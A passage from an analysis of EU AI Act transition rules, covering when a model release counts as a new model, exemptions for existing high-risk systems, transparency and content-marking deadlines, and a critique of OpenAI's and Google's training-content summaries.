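Under the opposing reading, each named release is a new model. This reading is based more on the Act than on the guidelines. The transition covers models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 was not yet available on that date. Recital 97 also supports this reading because it refers to fine-tuning models "into new models". The Court of Justice could find that the Commission had applied the transition too broadly, especially as courts tend to read exceptions narrowly.

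The transition's likely purpose also supports this reading. It gives providers time to reconstruct old records and adapt practices they adopted before the rules were clear. Anthropic and Google brought out these two releases after the Commission had published its guidelines and template. They could document the latest training much more easily than they could reconstruct how they had built a model years earlier.

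This argument is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image than for Opus 4.1. The Act defines general-purpose models by what they can do, and an image generator performs a different task from the text model whose name it shares. A court that focused on capabilities might hesitate to treat them as one model. However, the Commission's lifecycle rule makes no exception for a new type of output.

The rules for summaries give this reading limited support. The European Commission requires separate summaries for versions with different training data, each due by the day of release, which could suggest that each version has its own deadline. But the Commission was explaining how to divide information between summaries, and in its transition rules it based the deadline on when the model was released.

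Regulators could also judge whether a model is new by how it behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out one such approach. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and the guidelines contain no behavioural test for a provider's own updates.

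For now, the first reading is the better guide to enforcement. Under EU case law, the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines without good reason, so it would struggle to fine Anthropic for relying on them if Anthropic could show that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run. The AI Office has been able to demand such information since August 2026. Outside researchers cannot demand it, so they have grounds to suspect a breach when a summary is missing, but they cannot prove one from its absence alone.

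The question remains legally open. The Court of Justice has not settled it, and the European Commission described its approach as one it takes "for now".

### What the longer deadline encourages

If the first reading is right, a provider that keeps training an old model can sell a much stronger version without publishing a summary. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can also postpone the Act's safety duties. A competitor that starts with a fresh pre-training run has to meet all of these duties on the day of release. The provider of the older model also has a reason to disclose little about how it made each version, since outsiders then cannot check its claim to the later deadline.

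The incentive is probably weak where it concerns only paperwork, because a summary costs very little compared with training a large model, and developers have strong commercial reasons to pre-train new ones. The safety duties matter more because heavy additional training can give a model dangerous new abilities, which the provider would have no duty under the Act to evaluate until August 2027.

The advantage is also smaller for later releases. Opus 4.1 would get almost two years to comply, but a version released in December 2026 from an equally old pre-training run would get only about eight months. By 2 August 2027, the provider must bring the whole model into compliance, including every version still on sale. Its training-data summary would have to cover data added since 2025 as well as the original data.

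Providers may withdraw some releases before August 2027. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 and every other version from the same pre-training run before then, it could argue that it had never owed a summary of training data for any of them, even though the model rules applied the whole time Opus 4.1 was on the market.

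## Applications that were already in use

The AI Act has separate transition rules for AI systems. Some systems already in use had to comply as soon as a rule began, others had four extra months, and many high-risk systems may never have to comply if their design stays the same.

Two hypothetical products illustrate the differences. One is a general chatbot that writes text and makes images. Its developer launched it in the EU in 2024 and runs it on its own model. The other is a recruitment tool that a software vendor launched in early 2025. It ranks job applicants with another company's language model, which the vendor pays to use.

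The chatbot's developer has until August 2027 to document its model, but it already has to meet some rules for the chatbot itself. For the recruitment tool, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the vendor is responsible for the tool, and an exemption for the model does not cover the tool, or vice versa.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model inside it, as with the chatbot. A national authority would normally supervise the recruitment tool.

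### High-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules for lawful systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

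The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date. For systems meant for private customers, this exemption has no end date. An employer could still be using the same recruitment tool in 2035 even if its vendor never carried out a conformity assessment.

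By postponing the rules, legislators also let more systems qualify for the exemption. Under the original Act, a vendor would have had to release a recruitment tool before 2 August 2026 for it to qualify. Now a tool released in November 2027 can qualify.

According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully on the market before the relevant date. The recruitment vendor could therefore keep taking on new customers in 2028. The term "unit" suits medical devices better than online services, where every customer may use the same copy, but a new subscription to an unchanged tool should qualify by the same reasoning.

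Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The vendor therefore cannot rely on the exemption indefinitely if it markets its recruitment tool to city councils. Article 111(1) sets a later deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas, if the components were on the market before 2 August 2027.

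### Replacing the model inside a system

A product's design is hard to keep unchanged when it relies on another company's model. Model developers often release new models and withdraw old ones, so the recruitment vendor may have to switch even if the old model still works well. A switch before 2 December 2027 does not affect the exemption. After that date, the vendor would lose the exemption if the switch counted as a significant change in design, and would have to meet all the high-risk rules.

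The Act does not define "significant change". Under Recital 177, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act does define (European Commission, *Recital 177*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the definition as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

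This definition fits exempt systems poorly because they may never have had a conformity assessment. Without one, the vendor has no baseline for judging the changed system and no list of planned changes. The vendor would have to imagine that the old tool had met the requirements, then ask whether the new model would have put that compliance in doubt.

There is a good case that replacing the language model in a recruitment application would count as a significant change in design. The model does most of the ranking, and a different one might rank the same applicants differently or treat some groups less fairly. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists changes of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and a new language model could easily matter more to applicants than a new operating system. Recital 39 of the Omnibus also makes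 the protection of later units depend on an "unchanged" design, although it later refers to "significant" changes.

However, the vendor could argue that a model is a replaceable part. The tool might keep the same purpose, scoring criteria and human checks after the switch. As Schnurr notes, software updates can count as maintenance under the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules if they do not affect compliance. Legislators also intended the exemption to prevent market disruption. If every switch to a new model ended the exemption, it would do little for products built on other companies' models.

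Schnurr discusses a nearly identical case, in which a vendor replaces the general-purpose model in a recruitment tool with a newer version, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. In his view, this may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update or the Act's exception for systems that continue to learn after release applies. That exception covers only changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

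Law firms disagree on how closely the two concepts match. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) treats them as the same, advising that the high-risk rules will apply to existing systems only if someone substantially modifies them. *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, which the German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte wrote before the Omnibus became law, argues that the tests are not identical because the exemption depends specifically on the original design. Its examples of risky changes include a new system architecture and structural changes to how the system functions. A new model could count as the latter. Recital 177 supports Orrick's reading but is not binding.

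The European Commission has not settled when a change brings an existing high-risk system under the rules. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. In June 2026, Schnurr expected the AI Office to cover substantial modifications in later guidelines. He suggested that it draw on EU guidance for medical devices, which gives examples of significant and minor software changes. That guidance is a close parallel because it also covers older products that keep their transition period only if they are not significantly changed.

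It is also unclear how much of a product counts as the system. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing from September, found little guidance on where one system ends and another begins. A recruitment platform might include an applicant database, a scheduling tool and a ranking function. Replacing the model behind the ranking function would change nearly all of that function but only a small part of the platform.

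For now, the best approach is to look at how the new model changes the tool. If the rankings, error rates and results for different groups barely change, the vendor has a reasonable case for keeping the exemption. If they change a lot, or the new model lets the tool do something new, such as interview candidates, the vendor should expect to lose it. The lifecycle rule for models can't be used to decide this, because a heavily retrained version of the same model could still significantly change a recruitment tool.

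The vendor can prepare by recording the system's design before December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte recommend documenting the data, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds and technical setup, and then reviewing every later change. The vendor could also run the old and new models on the same set of applications and keep the results. Alternatively, it could carry out a conformity assessment that allows for future model changes, but it would then be doing much of the work it was exempt from.

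If the vendor loses the exemption, it will need help from the model's developer. The Digital Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. A vendor that expects to change models should negotiate the agreement before it switches.

Customers can also bring a system under the rules. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants, then uses it to assess staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the changed system. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general chatbot also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the company built the tool in 2028, the chatbot's launch in 2024 would not exempt it.

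### Bans and chatbot notices

The Act's bans also apply to systems that were already in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices that have been illegal since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An employer that used the recruitment tool to infer its staff's emotions from video could not defend this by arguing that the tool predated the ban.

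A ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the Digital Omnibus, the ban can apply to a general image generator even if its provider never intended such uses, provided that users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The chatbot's developer therefore had to check its existing image features before that date.

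From 2 August 2026, providers of existing chatbots also had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty applies whatever the system's release date. The provider must tell each user by the start of their first interaction, unless it is already obvious, and a notice buried in the terms of use is not enough.

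The recruitment tool's vendor has no such duty if the tool only ranks written applications, because applicants do not interact with it. If the tool also interviewed applicants through a chatbot, the vendor would have had to add a notice by August 2026.

Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts unchanged high-risk systems from the whole Act except the prohibitions, and so from the duty to tell people about the AI. The European Commission rejects this reading in a footnote to its guidelines, saying that the exemption covers only the high-risk rules and that the transparency duties apply separately. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, but the guidelines are not binding.

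Organisations that use AI systems also have transparency duties. They must tell people when they use emotion recognition or sort people into categories by biometric data, and they must label deepfakes and some published AI-written text. These duties also began on 2 August 2026, and they apply even if the system is older. The European Commission does not expect organisations to label deepfakes they made before that date. But an organisation that generated a text on a matter of public interest in July and published it in September may have had to label it. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

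### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as AI-generated. Article 111(4), which the Omnibus added, gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. This four-month extension applied only to the marking requirement. Systems released on or after 2 August had no grace period, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms.

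From 2 August, the chatbot's developer therefore had to tell users that they were talking to an AI, but it had until 2 December to start marking the chatbot's output. It does not have to mark anything the chatbot produced before August. Article 111(4) has no condition about design changes, so on its wording the developer would have kept the extension even if it had replaced the chatbot's model in September.

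The recruitment vendor may have marking duties too, for example if its tool writes messages to applicants. Slaughter and May point out that the duty falls on the provider of the system, not directly on the developer of the model. In practice, vendors often need the model's developer to supply the marking technology. The European Commission allows exceptions for standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's material.

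Plain text is the hardest content to mark because it has no file to hold a label. According to Slaughter and May, one method slightly changes the model's choice of words to create a pattern that software can detect. This can affect the quality of the text, and heavy editing can remove the pattern. The separate code of practice on AI-generated content exempts texts of up to 200 tokens.

These deadlines do not depend on the age of the model. A chatbot built on a model from 2024 had to mark its output by December 2026, eight months before the model's developer must publish a training-content summary.

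### Dates for existing systems

| Rule | Treatment of existing systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | No exemption | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on generating non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | No exemption | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | No exemption | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | No exemption | 2 August 2026 |
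| Labelling deepfakes and some published text | No exemption for older systems; no need to label deepfakes made, or text published, before this date | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Four extra months for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for those systems; from release for later ones |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Exempt unless the design changes significantly from this date | 2 December 2027 |
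| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Exempt unless the design changes significantly from this date | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply even if unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of certain large EU databases, on the market before 2 August 2027 | Must comply even if unchanged | 31 December 2030 |

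## OpenAI: from GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the model rules began to apply, and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. It has published training-content summaries for only some of the models in this series. It does not explain why, either in the summaries or on its help page, *EU AI Act*, which links to them.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also published a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety testing. In it, OpenAI wrote that the training data included public information from the internet, information from partner organisations, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Euractiv's Maximilian Henning reported that month that GPT-5 appeared to lack the summary the Act requires, according to the later article *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*.

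In December 2025, Open Future published the fullest criticism, an opinion piece by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller titled *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. They compared the system card's description with the Commission's template and found it far less detailed than the template requires. They also argued that OpenAI, by signing the Code of Practice, had expressly accepted the duty to publish a summary. They urged the Commission to remind providers of their obligations.

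The Commission could not yet fine anyone. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission has questioned whether leading AI companies comply, since their disclosures remain vague. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still found no summary from OpenAI for any model.

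OpenAI has since published several summaries, but apparently none for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. In December 2026, AIAL listed neither model's summary as published or missing. It did list a missing summary for GPT-OSS, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. AIAL leaves out models whose providers have until 2027, so it may have counted GPT-5 as an earlier model. It may also have made a mistake, because its *GPT-5.5* (2026) page dates that model's release to 7 August 2025 instead of April 2026.

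OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish a summary for GPT-5 only if GPT-5 shares a large pre-training run with a model OpenAI released in the EU before 2 August 2025. OpenAI doesn't say in its summaries that it does. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) weakly suggests that it doesn't. In a field for general-purpose models that generated training data, OpenAI lists GPT-5 separately from its "GPT-4 family models" and its o-series of reasoning models, but it may just have been using product names.

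OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 covers only that model and later releases, not GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. In it, OpenAI states that it did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. However, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents GPT-5.2 as the latest model family in the GPT-5 series. Both documents can be correct if OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5.2 from scratch and kept the GPT-5 name for commercial reasons. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would then still need their own summary. Either OpenAI has been in breach over GPT-5 for 16 months, or it is relying on the transition rules without saying so publicly.

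### Three nearly identical summaries

OpenAI has published summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, as well as for some image models. The summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cover nine months of releases. Each is seven pages long and follows the Commission's template, and apart from the model's name the wording hardly changes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) differ from the GPT-5.2 document mainly in these answers:

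| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed on the EU market | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date on the summary | 30 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Latest data collection mentioned | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
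| Video data | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Named sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

### Who the provider is and how much data it used

The template begins with the provider's identity, and OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, as the provider of all three models. Because that company is established in the EU, OpenAI says it does not need an authorised representative there. The only contact detail given is a Dublin postal address. OpenAI's help page has an online form for copyright complaints, but the summary does not mention it.

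The Commission gives providers three size bands for reporting the approximate amount of each type of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. For all three models, OpenAI chose the top band for text, images and audio.

These answers show that the models used very large datasets, which few would have doubted. The largest dataset in the middle band for text can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the top band has no upper limit. Kieran Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, found that GPT-5.5 falls into the same text band as an open model with only three billion parameters. Of the eleven entries he compared, six were in the top band and five in the middle one. OpenAI isn't to blame for the lack of detail, since it answered the question the Commission set.

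The only visible change in size is in video, which moved from the middle band for GPT-5.2 to the top band for GPT-5.5. The increase could be small or very large. OpenAI also says it represented the audiovisual material "in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". A film company therefore can't tell whether OpenAI trained on its pictures and sound or mostly on its subtitles.

OpenAI is imprecise about the date of the latest data for GPT-5.2. It writes that it collected "some data" no later than August 2025, which leaves open when it collected the rest. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises similar wording in Anthropic's summaries for giving the impression of information without committing the company to anything. The GPT-6 Astra summary does give an exact day, four weeks before the model's release.

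### Public, licensed and private datasets

The Commission asks providers to name the large public datasets they used. OpenAI names one, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation updates regularly, but doesn't say which editions it used. AIAL points out that this matters because each edition contains the pages collected at a particular time. A publisher that knew the edition could look for its own pages in it, but without that information it learns only that they might be in the archive.

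OpenAI also ticks the boxes for images, video and audio from public datasets. It describes these datasets as broad collections from public repositories, online platforms and specialised websites but names none of them, so a photographer is not told which ones to search.

OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has concluded commercial licensing agreements with rights holders or their representatives. None of the other yes-or-no questions in its summaries has an "Other" box. OpenAI explains that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include the right to display a partner's content to users, access to non-public archives, or both. It also selects text, images, video and audio as the types of content concerned, which it would need to do only if the answer were "yes".

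This answer leaves open whether OpenAI paid any partner specifically for training data. OpenAI adds that it does not seek partnerships solely to access publicly available data. A news publisher might infer that OpenAI would not pay just to train on articles that anyone can read online, though OpenAI doesn't say this directly.

OpenAI answers "yes" to the question about private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers. The template calls for the names of such datasets only if they are publicly known, and OpenAI enters "N/A". In its general description, OpenAI says partners gave it access to data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts", which would fit almost any dataset.

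Another field covers sources that fit none of the other categories. As an example, OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office and knowledge work. It does not specify their professions, how many took part or how much data they produced.

### Web crawling

The clearest gap between the Commission's template and OpenAI's answers is on web crawling. The Commission asks for a summary of the most relevant domain names, which Open Future describes as the top 10% by volume of content scraped. OpenAI names no domains and instead lists categories, including research and patent repositories, government sites, document-sharing services and regional portals.

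OpenAI answered a question about domain names by listing categories. A scientific publisher can guess that OpenAI crawled research sites, but it can't find out whether its own site was among the largest sources. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported some confusion about the scope of the requirement after the template came out. Uncertainty about how long the list should be might excuse one that is too short, but OpenAI published no list. AIAL found in August 2026 that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled.

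Unlike some providers, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot. Website owners need the name to block the crawler. But GPTBot cannot account for the whole period of collection, because OpenAI introduced it in 2023 and the summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 describe crawling from about 2018.

The summary for GPT-6 Astra moves the start back, without explanation, to March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Perhaps the company used pages that someone else had collected, or gave the age of the pages rather than the date of collection. It may also have corrected an earlier mistake, in which case the other two summaries could be wrong.

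### User data and synthetic data

The template has two questions about user data. OpenAI answers that it did not use people's interactions with the model itself, but did use data from its other products and services. It names ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant.

The "no" probably refers only to conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, which nobody outside OpenAI could have used before its release. OpenAI may still have trained the model on the many ChatGPT conversations people had with older models. It says it "may" use these, depending on each user's settings, but does not say how much of this data it used.

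OpenAI gives more specific answers to the questions on synthetic data, which is material generated by AI models. For example, it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on the output of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. But it introduces these names with "including", so the list may be incomplete. It also mentions specialised internal models and third-party models without naming them.

These answers are of limited help to rights holders. A novelist who wanted to know what data lay behind the synthetic data in GPT-5.2 would look for a summary for GPT-5, which apparently does not exist, or one for the GPT-4 family, which OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish. AIAL criticises the GPT-5.5 summary for not describing the training data of the models that generated its synthetic data.

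### Copyright opt-outs and illegal content

OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what they may collect. It also says it did not design the crawler to get around paywalls or captchas, or to reach password-protected pages. For public datasets such as Common Crawl, it takes steps to apply opt-outs for domains where signals are available. It consults a US government list of websites known for piracy when deciding what to exclude.

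This is one of the more useful parts of the summary because a website owner can act on it. Its main weakness is that blocking GPTBot now does not show what happened to pages OpenAI already had, and owners could not have named the crawler in robots.txt before 2023. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removes such pages when it trains a new model. Robots.txt also doesn't help an author whose work appears on someone else's website, since only the site's operator controls the file.

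The template also covers the removal of illegal content. OpenAI says its measures "may include" automated filters, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. AIAL objects that "may" leaves unclear which of these measures OpenAI used for the model.

### When OpenAI published the summaries

The Commission's template opens with a note that providers must complete it before placing the model on the EU market. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its model Apertus 1.5 reproduces this note, but OpenAI's summaries omit it.

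The GPT-5.2 summary is dated 231 days after the model's release, but that is the date of its last update, so OpenAI may have published an earlier version. AIAL assessed a GPT-5.5 summary dated 26 June 2026, and a later copy is dated 29 July. The later copy is still marked "v1" and doesn't list any changes, so readers can't tell what OpenAI revised or when it first published the summary.

Even so, the GPT-5.2 summary was almost certainly late. The researchers writing in Tech Policy Press found no OpenAI summary in early March 2026, nearly 12 weeks after the model's release. They could have overlooked one, since OpenAI's summaries are hard to find. AIAL eventually found them through a general help page on the AI Act, separate from the model documentation. But OpenAI has not given an earlier date for the GPT-5.2 document.

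The GPT-5.5 summary was probably late too. If the June edition was the first, OpenAI published it about nine weeks after releasing the model. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives that model's release date as 9 July and its summary date as 23 July, though the summary date is again that of the last update.

OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra 2 September 2026, one day before the model's release. This was an improvement on earlier models, and it suggests that enforcement made a difference, because GPT-6 Astra was the first new GPT generation since the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August. The summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna fit this explanation, since they are all dated in the last ten days of July, just before that power began.

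OpenAI gives 3 September as the date it placed GPT-6 Astra on the market. The model first went to a limited number of organisations that day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, so OpenAI seems to accept that a restricted release can start the Act's duties.

### "All subsequent releases"

In each of the three summaries, OpenAI states that the information on types and quantities of training data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This follows from the Commission's lifecycle rule. If GPT-5.5 and a later release are one model under that rule, it makes sense for them to share a summary.

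OpenAI makes the statement before the later releases exist, but the Commission requires each version to be named. A general promise about future releases does not do this, and it cannot replace an update when the training data changes.

Readers can't apply the statement either, because OpenAI doesn't say which releases belong to which lifecycle. The latest GPT-5.5 summary is dated 29 July 2026, after the release of GPT-5.6, but its field for covered models lists only "GPT-5.5". That field should also list GPT-5.6 Sol if it is a later version of GPT-5.5; if it is a different model, it needs its own summary.

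The statement is easier to defend because the answers are vague. If a model's training data is already in the top size band, OpenAI could add trillions of tokens without changing its answer. New web pages would probably fit one of its broad website categories. OpenAI could therefore argue that the summary already reflects almost any new data and needs no update. A provider that listed its top domains would have to revise the list when those domains changed.

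The answer on user data would be harder to apply to later versions. Once GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT, OpenAI could train a later version on people's conversations with it. The "no" to training on interactions with the model would then be wrong for that version. OpenAI limits its statement to types and quantities of data, so it may not mean this answer to cover later releases. In that case, the summary would be incomplete for them.

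### Which releases have their own summary

| Release | Date | Own summary | Older summary that might cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None found | None |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | None found | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Yes | Not needed |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | None found | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2026 | Yes | Not needed |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Yes | Not needed |
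| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | Yes | Not needed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Summer 2026 | None found | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Not needed |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | None found | GPT-6 Astra |

The older summaries in the last column apply only if the two releases came from the same pre-training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

GPT-5.6 is the most puzzling case, because OpenAI released three models under that name and apparently published a summary for only one, Luna, the cheapest. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on their launch, gives prices per million input tokens of $5 for Sol, $2.50 for Terra and $1 for Luna. AIAL suggests that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Luna were its base model.

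It seems more likely that Sol builds on GPT-5.5. Developers usually make their cheapest models smaller than their best ones, so Luna would be an unlikely starting point for Sol. Sol came out less than three months after GPT-5.5, and OpenAI could have produced it by training GPT-5.5 further. Luna, a much smaller model, may have had its own pre-training run, which would explain why it has a summary and Sol does not.

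GPT-5.4 shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 nano has its own summary, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* calls it the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5.4. The larger model, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes as the latest reasoning model in the GPT-5 series, appears to have no summary. OpenAI could have made the larger model by training GPT-5.2 further, in which case the GPT-5.2 summary might cover it.

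The medium-sized models fit this explanation less well. Terra's price suggests that it is smaller than Sol but larger than Luna, so one would expect it to have a summary, as Luna does. The same question applies to GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI may have derived these models from larger ones by distillation, but the Commission's guidelines don't settle whether that produces a new model. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes or how it made them, so outsiders can't check.

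AIAL plans to treat Luna and Sol as separate models in future assessments, partly because it believes that both pose systemic risk. Systemic risk is a reason to want more information about Sol, but under the guidelines it doesn't determine whether a model is new, so two versions of one model can both pose systemic risk and still share a summary.

OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August 2026, and its safety document for the update again described the training data for both models in one general paragraph. Luna's summary was only weeks old, so OpenAI had little reason to publish a new one unless it had added important new data. The updated Sol raises the same question as the original, because there is still no public document that names the model and follows the template.

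GPT-6.2 was still too recent in December 2026 for its missing summary to prove much. AIAL had not put it on either of its lists and may not have assessed it yet. If GPT-6.2 came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could update the existing summary and add the new name. If it came from a new run, its own summary was due on the day of release.

The lifecycle rule can therefore explain most of the gaps from GPT-5.2 onwards, but this doesn't show that OpenAI complied. The AI Office can ask which releases share a pre-training run. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright as well as safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

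### Why the answers lack detail

OpenAI does not explain in the summaries why it withholds the names of domains. The template has space for additional comments directly below the question, where the company entered "N/A" in all three documents. On its help page, OpenAI says only that it publishes the summaries in accordance with its obligations under Article 53(1)(d).

The best argument in its favour is that the Commission never intended the summary to be exhaustive. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and Maynard notes that it is meant to inform the public without forcing companies to reveal trade secrets. AIAL says the GPT-5.5 summary lost marks mainly for general answers where the Commission encourages more detail, which is not the same as requiring it.

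Critics of OpenAI agree that the template is partly to blame. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the AI Office for settling for broad ranges when it could have required exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. Those ranges explain why OpenAI reports only "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, but the template specifically calls for the domain names that OpenAI left out.

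Open Future also rejects the trade-secret argument. Warso and Keller believe that all the leading developers pre-train their models on essentially the same public web data. If so, their lists of top domains would look almost the same, and publishing them would reveal little. Warso and Keller suspected that companies were waiting for someone else to publish first and were reluctant to admit how similar their data was.

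The dates on OpenAI's summaries support the suspicion that it was waiting, though possibly for the Commission's powers to begin rather than for a competitor. Nobody can yet test the claim about similar data, because no provider has published its list. The claim may also be too broad, because even if all developers share the same largest sources, a ranking by volume could reveal less obvious websites that one developer had found useful.

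Legal risk may be a stronger motive than competition, because a list of domains would give publishers evidence for copyright claims against OpenAI. But the Act requires the summary partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a provider can hardly use the risk of such claims as a reason to leave the names out.

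## Google: one disclosure for the Gemini 3 family

Google covers most of its Gemini 3 models in a single training-content summary, whereas OpenAI publishes a summary for only some releases. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, covers "The Gemini 3 Pro family of models". Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified or fine-tuned version of any earlier model, and that each later member of the family is based on it. The summary lists seven later members, ending with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

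### Why Gemini 3 Pro had no transition period

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the duties applied from that day because the release date, not the training date, decides which deadline applies. Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing about the world, as January 2025, seven months before the model rules began to apply.

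Google could claim the 2027 deadline only if Gemini 3 Pro shared a large pre-training run with an earlier model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. That claim is very hard to sustain because Google states that the model is not a modification. Google said the same at launch in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The July summary is marked "v1", so it was probably the first edition and more than seven months late. Until then, the public had only the model card's brief account of the training data, which mentions web documents, commercially licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Open Future quoted that account in December 2025 when it argued that providers should not be free to ignore the Commission's template.

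Because the whole family came out after August 2025, counting it as one model mainly affects the paperwork, not the deadline.

### What "based on" means

Google refers readers to the model cards for details of each later model, but the cards don't always provide them. The training data section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for the February update, says only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and directs readers to the older card, which can't describe anything Google added later.

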